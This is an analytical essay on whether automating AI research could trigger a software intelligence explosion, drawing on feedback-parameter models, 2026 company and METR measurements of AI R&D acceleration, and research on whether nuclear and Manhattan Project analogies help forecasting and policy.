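Forethought researchers published two studies of this feedback in 2025. They studied a software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves through better methods alone, without more chips. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a quantity called *r*, the number of times that the efficiency of AI software doubles when total research effort to date doubles. If better software supplies research effort in proportion to its efficiency, progress accelerates when *r* is above one and slows when it is below one. In a simple model of this kind:

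speed of progress = starting speed × (gain in efficiency)^(1 − 1/*r*)

The table applies this formula to Aschenbrenner's forecast. In every row, AI research starts at ten times its old pace, which would bring five orders of magnitude of progress in a year if that pace stayed constant.

| *r* | Time for each doubling of efficiency | Time to gain five orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19 per cent longer than the last | Almost 6 years |
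| 1.0 | Same as the last | 1 year |
| 1.2 | 11 per cent shorter than the last | About 5 months |
| 2.0 | 29 per cent shorter than the last | About 2 months |

Aschenbrenner's rough figures, a 100-fold improvement from a tenfold increase in staff, correspond to an *r* of 2. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a median *r* of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They assumed that fully automated research would start at 2 to 32 times the recent pace, and that efficiency could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching its limits.

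From these ranges they estimated a 60 per cent chance that, once AI can fully automate AI research, it will compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They gave about a 20 per cent chance that it will compress more than ten years into less than one. A leap comparable to the hydrogen bomb's is therefore possible in their model, but a smaller one is more likely.

The main objection to these models is that nobody has observed AI research with many more researchers but no more computing power. Both grew together in the past data, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. People also did nearly all the research in that period. The wide range for *r* reflects some of this uncertainty, but the form of the models could also be wrong, for example if better methods depend on larger training runs.

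Cunningham and colleagues made an estimate based on more recent evidence. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in staff or computing power if:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × 6.5 > 1

The return to research plays the same role as *r*. They estimate it at about one, because methods, research staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. The index is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which on past trends rises about 15 points with each tenfold gain in computing power or efficiency. The formula uses natural logarithms, so this equals 6.5 points per logarithmic unit. At that rate, Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude would add about 75 points, compared with the 20 points that separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet from GPT-5.

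The condition therefore holds if each additional point makes research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate the gain at no more than 9 per cent, based on a 2026 report by Anthropic's staff that its models made them about four times as productive. They assumed that AI had given engineers no clear benefit in early 2025, when Anthropic's leading model scored 16 points lower than its 2026 successor. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded. They concluded that AI progress was not yet accelerating by itself, but that the feedback was growing stronger.

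That conclusion depends heavily on uncertain figures. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that AI methods improve tenfold a year, not threefold. If that is right and all else is equal, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent, and a gain of 9 per cent would exceed it. But they think the staff's fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4 per cent a point. METR (2026), reviewing an earlier Anthropic report in May, gave little weight to a similar staff survey, partly because its own research had found that people answer such questions inaccurately. The feedback may therefore already have passed one, though the estimate gives more reason to think that it has not.

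Money creates a slower feedback loop. If better AI earns companies more, they can buy more chips and data, which improve AI further. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop could push total feedback above one even if software alone would not. The loop also gives outsiders more chances to intervene. For example, local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

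Even a chain reaction in AI research might not produce superintelligence. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate first in work that computers can easily check, such as programming and mathematics, and improve more slowly elsewhere. The leap would then be large on some measures and small on others, as it was for nuclear weapons.

### What AI companies measured in 2026

Some companies now publish figures on AI's part in their own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that AI agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would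 have taken a person four to eight hours, and the agents did very little high-level planning.

OpenAI published a second report, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the report's estimates of how many tasks agents finished without human help.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
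|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23 per cent | 46 per cent |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13 per cent | 35 per cent |

Agents improved rapidly between March and October. In October, they did better on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long. But results varied greatly by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

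How much agents speed up research depends on more than their 46 per cent success rate. Even if these tasks made up all of a researcher's work and handing them to agents took no time, people would still have to do the other 54 per cent. They could therefore get through at most 1.85 times as much work as before, compared with 1.3 times in March. Explaining tasks and checking results would reduce that gain, but agents may add to it by doing useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for.

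Researchers also choose which tasks to give to agents. If they hand over harder work as agents improve, the success rate will understate the improvement. The rate will overstate how much of research agents could do if researchers keep the work that agents do badly. Sarma and colleagues suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should revise their assumptions once AI has substantially automated more than 50 per cent of AI research. OpenAI's 46 per cent is the share of assigned tasks that agents finished, not the share of all research that they do, so it doesn't show that AI is close to that threshold.

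Spending on agents has also risen steeply. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 worth by the November report. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports up to $23,000 a day for the heaviest users. These figures do not measure how much progress the money buys. OpenAI wrote in September that overall progress would probably not keep up with such measures, because the least automatable tasks and the supply of computing power would become bottlenecks. Its researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025.

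METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the figure to 1.4.

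*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the current speed-up, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

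This is the best public evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but outsiders cannot fully check it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. In a companion study, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought those models might have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated research.

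A doubled pace matches the early part of Aschenbrenner's slower timetable. After a year at that pace, AI would be about one year ahead of its old trend, compared with nine years ahead in his full forecast. A doubled pace also doesn't show whether the feedback is above one, which would mean a chain reaction in which the pace keeps rising even without more staff or chips. A single large improvement in research tools could double the pace once without raising it any further.

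Observers disagree about what these reports show. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement (RSI) could be less than a year away if current trends continue. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that such extrapolations rely on tests that are much tidier than real research. Extending METR's test results suggests that the best models should complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80 per cent reliability. Naam calculates that OpenAI's internal data support a task length of only about 12 minutes, a 133-fold difference.

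Naam's comparison is a good reason not to use test results to forecast automated research. But 80 per cent reliability is a strict standard when some real tasks may be impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. At 50 per cent reliability, OpenAI's October figures suggest a task length of about two hours. Agents that fail often can still speed up research if people can spot the failures easily.

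To estimate the feedback directly, researchers would need to know how much more a company discovers when it gives the same staff a better model but no more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomised experiments and ask companies to publish how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents. They found no public data on the share spent on agents.

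## Do historical analogies help people forecast and decide?

In experiments, experts forecast more accurately when they followed a fixed procedure for comparing a problem with past cases. They did best when they could think of more than one case, but most public uses of the nuclear comparison rely on a single famous one.

### Manhattan Projects and Hiroshimas

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, published 32 recommendations on 19 November 2024. According to MeriTalk, the top one was to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. The report defined AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain. Axios' *US-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) linked the proposal to a bipartisan wish to outcompete China, at a time when neither Congress nor the Trump administration planned much regulation of AI.

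Officials soon took up the phrase. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). His department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. Later that year, President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order, published in the Federal Register, called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

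These officials meant different things by the phrase. The commission wanted a programme to build AGI, Wright was describing a race between countries, and Trump's order concerns the use of AI to speed up scientific research. None of them was forecasting how far superintelligence would outdo AGI, so the phrase's popularity does not support Aschenbrenner's case for a second leap.

Yvette Cooper invoked Hiroshima in an essay she wrote as British foreign secretary in July 2026, reported in *UK's Cooper warns of an AI 'Hiroshima' without rules* (Stan, 2026). She argued that countries reached agreements on nuclear weapons only after Hiroshima had shown how terrible they were, and that the world must not wait for an AI equivalent.

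Agreements to control nuclear weapons took many years, and Hiroshima alone was not enough to bring them about. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it. The two countries did not sign a treaty restricting nuclear tests until 1963, after both had built hydrogen bombs and the Cuban missile crisis had brought them close to war.

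In *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) puts the chance of some kind of AI disaster above 90 per cent. He discusses a paper from the think tank Chatham House that argues only a major crisis will get governments to coordinate, and he thinks even this is too optimistic. He notes that a handful of states controlled nuclear weapons, whereas AI companies compete for profit while the United States and China compete for power.

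People also draw different advice from the same events. The commission treated the Manhattan Project as a model for winning a race. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) pointed out that the United States had been racing against a German bomb that was not coming. In June 1942, Hitler decided against an all-out effort after his advisers estimated that a bomb would take three to four years. American leaders could not have known this at the time and found strong evidence of it only in late 1944. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) concludes that scientists have considerable influence over what they build and therefore a heavy responsibility.

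All of these lessons are defensible. To choose between them, a government would need facts about the present that can't be learned from the Manhattan Project, such as whether a rival is really racing and how much AI researchers can influence their employers.

### What scholars take from nuclear history

The most thorough defence of the comparison is the political scientist Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), which reviews 43 scholarly works. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works on AI and nuclear technology, then followed up their references. She included only works that mainly aimed to give insight into AI's risks or governance, drew explicitly and in enough depth on nuclear history, theory or institutions, and made recommendations about AI.

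She sorted the 43 works into four problem areas:

- Some study the early years of a transformative technology. Zaidi and Dafoe found that between 1944 and 1951, governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive, including an international monopoly on dangerous nuclear work.
- Others are about security and strategy. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of a race for patents. They found that investment in safety can increase danger, because it encourages developers to deploy immature systems sooner.
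- Works on international institutions often consider the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, as a model for AI. Most of them stress that software is much harder to monitor than nuclear material.
- The newest group covers safety rules within a country. Wasil and colleagues borrow a principle from nuclear power, that developers should have to show that their work keeps certain risks below limits set in advance.

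Hatz's main finding is that scholars use the analogy in several ways that do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be closely alike, such as borrowing concepts. For example, *Superintelligence Strategy* adapts mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither side would attack because both would be destroyed. It suggests that countries could deter each other from seeking dominance through superintelligence by threatening to disable the AI facilities involved.

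Scholars also look to history for mistakes to avoid. Soviet spies learned the Manhattan Project's secrets despite its strict security. Ord concludes from this that AI developers should not postpone safety work until just before they achieve powerful AI, because key ideas would leak, rivals would be close behind, and little time would remain for it. Finally, bold proposals from the 1940s make it easier to discuss equally bold ones today, even though the earlier ones failed.

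Differences between the two technologies can also be informative. For example, researchers who concluded that nuclear-style inspections would fail for software turned to the chips that AI needs, because inspectors can count physical objects.

Some critics of the analogy use it in this way. Gibbons thinks nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy, but she finds one of them helpful. The American president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few AI companies can decide on their own to release systems that might eventually harm millions of people. She sees a danger in giving one person so much responsibility in both cases. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that for AI, as for nuclear weapons, countries should learn to govern the technology at home before they aim for international frameworks.

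Hatz makes a good case that the nuclear analogy can give people ideas. Her review cannot show how often the analogy misleads them, because she selected works that used it to make recommendations. The review describes how scholars used nuclear history but does not establish whether their advice was good, and most of that advice has not yet been tested.

The review also concerns governance, not the speed of AI progress, and a historical case must resemble AI much more closely to support a forecast than to suggest a policy. A government can borrow the idea of inspections from the IAEA and change every detail. But a forecaster who applies the seven-year gap or thousandfold gain from the history of the bombs to AI assumes that similar causes are at work, and AI has no known equivalent of the difference between chemical and nuclear energy.

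The choice of nuclear event also matters. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, argues that present AI dangers are less like a nuclear attack than like nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause. It warns that equating AI with the immediate effects of an attack could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

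### Would the differences make AI slower or faster?

Most critics of the comparison want to stop governments from copying nuclear policy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, argue that the differences matter more than the similarities. Companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments built two. There is also a fairly clear line between peaceful and military nuclear work, since a country can run power stations without enriching uranium to bomb grade. AI has no such line, because a system that helps scientists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

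These differences also affect how quickly AI might change the world, but they do not all point in the same direction.

Several analogies suggest that AI will bring slower and broader change than the bomb did. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* emphasises that AI is a general-purpose technology, meaning one with uses throughout the economy. Such a technology has its full effect only after many organisations have changed how they work, whereas the atomic bomb had its full effect the first time an air force used it.

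Electric power shows how long that can take. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economist Paul David, describes its arrival in American factories. Central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5 per cent of the power that drove factory machinery, and they did not supply half until about 1920. Owners gained most when they redesigned their buildings around the motors, but few did so while their old equipment still worked.

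Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make a similar case about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and on open-ended tasks. Their argument allows for a rapid leap in ability, but gives a reason to expect that such a leap would take longer to transform the economy.

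Other differences suggest that AI could spread much faster than nuclear weapons did. After the first atomic bombs, American factories took years to build a large arsenal, whereas a company can copy a finished AI model in minutes. Klyman and Piliero note that ChatGPT gained a million users within days of its release in 2022 and 100 million within months. They add that many models just one generation behind the leading ones are free to download, and that removing a model's safeguards is cheap and easy. Gibbons quotes two critics who recently argued in Foreign Affairs that nothing in the nuclear world resembles releasing a capability to the public that anyone can use and improve.

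AI has physical limits. Klyman and Piliero compare advanced chips to enriched uranium because nobody can train or run a leading model without them, and they write that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power. But each bomb uses up its nuclear material, while the chips that train one model can then run it or train the next. Hatz also reports an objection from Sastry and colleagues, who support controls on chips, that others can use a released model without repeating its training, which has no direct parallel in nuclear weapons.

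Private ownership could make change slower or faster. In *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, Poneman (2024) observes that private companies lead AI development, supply most of the money and own most of the intellectual property. He mentions an estimate that the opportunity is worth $14 quadrillion, more than a hundred times the world's annual output, but stresses its uncertainty. The hope of such profits attracts investment and speeds up development. But companies also sell each intermediate version, which gives the public more warning than the secret Manhattan Project did.

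Klyman and Piliero also think the advantages of AI do not level off, whereas those of nuclear weapons do, as the United States had found by the early 1960s. If greater AI ability kept bringing greater power, a second leap, to superintelligence, could matter more than the hydrogen bomb did. But they give no evidence for this difference, and AI could reach diminishing returns in many uses.

The reasons to expect a slow takeoff mostly concern how people use AI, while the reasons to expect a fast one mostly concern how easily developers can supply it. The reasons for a slow takeoff therefore matter more to forecasters who measure takeoff by economic growth, as Christiano does, than to those who measure it by AI's abilities.

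### How officials used the Korean War

The best-known study of analogies in a government decision is *Analogies at War* (1992), by the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong. He used declassified documents and interviews with former officials to examine why the United States sent large forces to Vietnam in 1965. Officials compared Vietnam with Korea, where the United States had fought from 1950 to 1953 to defend the South. They also compared it with Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, and with Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954.

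Khong argued that analogies help officials define a situation, judge what is at stake and find a possible response, and then assess whether that response will succeed, whether it is morally right and what dangers it carries.

The main objection is that politicians may choose a policy first and look for an analogy afterwards. Khong answered that officials relied on these comparisons in private as well as in public, and that the Korean War helps explain details of the policy they chose. Korea was a reason to intervene but also a reason for restraint, because China had entered that war when American forces approached its border. President Johnson sent troops to South Vietnam but limited the bombing of the North. Officials who cared only about avoiding another Munich would have had less reason to hold back.

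George Ball, a senior official, wrote a long memorandum in October 1964 arguing that Vietnam differed from Korea. The United States had fought in Korea under a United Nations mandate and with many allies. South Korea had a stable government, while South Vietnam's was in chaos. The Korean War had also begun with an open invasion, whereas the war in Vietnam had grown gradually from a rebellion. Ball's colleagues read these objections but kept using the analogy. Khong concluded that officials tend to choose analogies for their surface similarities and keep them even when others point out important differences.

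His study covers one set of decisions that turned out badly, so it cannot show how often analogies mislead governments. But it suggests a risk in calling AI the next Manhattan Project. A politician who accepts the comparison may also accept that AI development is a race, that losing it would be as bad as losing a world war, that the government should lead, and that enough money will bring success. Each of these claims could be true but needs its own evidence.

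A single analogy can also lead officials to overestimate a danger. In 1976 a soldier at an American army base died of a flu virus that scientists thought was related to the one that caused the 1918 pandemic. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. Preparing for a pandemic was reasonable, but officials could have stockpiled the vaccine and waited to see whether the virus spread. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May discuss this case in *Thinking in Time* (1986). They recommend that officials separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume, and then list the similarities and differences between any past case and the present one.

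### Do comparisons change people's opinions?

An analogy can influence people even when nobody states it. For *Seeing the Past in the Present* (1981), the psychologist Thomas Gilovich asked students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which a large country threatened a small one. Some read a description with irrelevant reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in railway boxcars and a briefing in "Winston Churchill Hall". Others read about refugees in small boats and a briefing in "Dean Rusk Hall", named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War. The students who read the Second World War version favoured stronger intervention, although they did not rate the crisis as any more similar to that war than the other students did.

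Experiments on metaphors have given less consistent results. For *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave people a short report on crime in a city. About three-quarters of those who read that crime was a "beast" proposed stronger law enforcement, compared with a little over half of those who read that it was a "virus". Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers tried to reproduce the effect in four experiments, published in 2014, but did not find it.

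Metaphors can also affect how people judge an AI system. In *Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (2020), Khadpe and colleagues had 260 people work with what they believed was an AI assistant. The researchers described it in different ways, for example as a toddler or an experienced butler, but did not change how it behaved. People rated the assistant more highly afterwards if the description had led them to expect little competence, apparently because it exceeded their expectations.

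None of these experiments tested the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. They give some reason to think the comparison could shift opinion about AI, but we can't use them to estimate by how much.

### Forecasting from several cases

Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, who study forecasting, tested whether a stricter method makes analogies more useful. For *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2007), they gave experts descriptions of eight real conflicts, including a hostile takeover and a dispute between nurses and their employer. The experts had to predict what the two sides had decided, choosing from a short list of possible outcomes. Some used their own judgement. Others followed a procedure:

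1. Each expert listed past conflicts that resembled the one in the description.
2. The expert rated how similar each of them was.
3. The expert noted which outcome on the list best matched how each past conflict had ended.
4. An administrator, not the expert, turned these answers into a forecast, using the outcome of the case that the expert had rated most similar.

| Method | Correct forecasts |
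|---|---|
| Guessing at random | 28 per cent |
| Experts using their own judgement | 32 per cent |
| Experts using the procedure | 46 per cent |
| Experts using the procedure who had at least two analogies and direct experience of the closest one | 60 per cent |

Experts who used only their own judgement did hardly better than chance. The procedure helped considerably, perhaps because experts had to commit to what each case implied and could not then adjust the forecast to fit their opinions.

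The 60 per cent figure is harder to interpret because experts who can name several similar conflicts, and who took part in one of them, probably know more about conflicts in general. The extra analogies may therefore not have caused all of the improvement. Hardly anyone alive has direct experience of the Manhattan Project, so even a careful forecaster using the nuclear analogy would almost certainly lack the experience those experts had.

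Nikolopoulos and colleagues later found a smaller benefit in *Relative Performance of Methods for Forecasting Special Events* (2015), where structured analogies improved accuracy by 8.4 per cent over unaided judgement. The gain increased with forecasters' expertise and with the number and quality of their analogies. But group discussion improved accuracy by 54.4 per cent, and the Delphi method, in which experts revise anonymous forecasts after seeing one another's answers, improved it by 27 per cent. Green and Armstrong had found no benefit from collaboration, so the value of working in groups may depend on the task.

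Acting out a conflict can also produce better forecasts than thinking about similar conflicts. In a 2011 study of nine conflicts, Green and Armstrong reported that groups of novices who role-played the two sides predicted 60 per cent of the decisions correctly. Role-playing could help governments anticipate how rivals would respond to a sudden advance in AI. It is much less likely to show whether the advance will happen, because that also depends on technical facts the players do not know.

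Evidence from forecasting tournaments also supports using groups of past cases. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang and colleagues found that a training course of less than an hour made people's forecasts of world events 6 to 11 per cent more accurate. The course taught them to start with how often similar events had happened, among other techniques. Because everyone in the training group learned all the techniques, the researchers could not tell how much each one contributed.

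These studies mostly tested events with a few possible outcomes that became known within months or years. The speed of an AI takeoff is a harder question, and people may not know the answer for a long time, so the accuracy figures do not carry over directly. Aschenbrenner's passage still falls short of the procedure because it relies on a single case. A forecaster following the procedure would list the hydrogen bomb alongside cases such as the telegraph and electric power, rate how closely each resembled AI, and record what each implied about the speed of takeoff.
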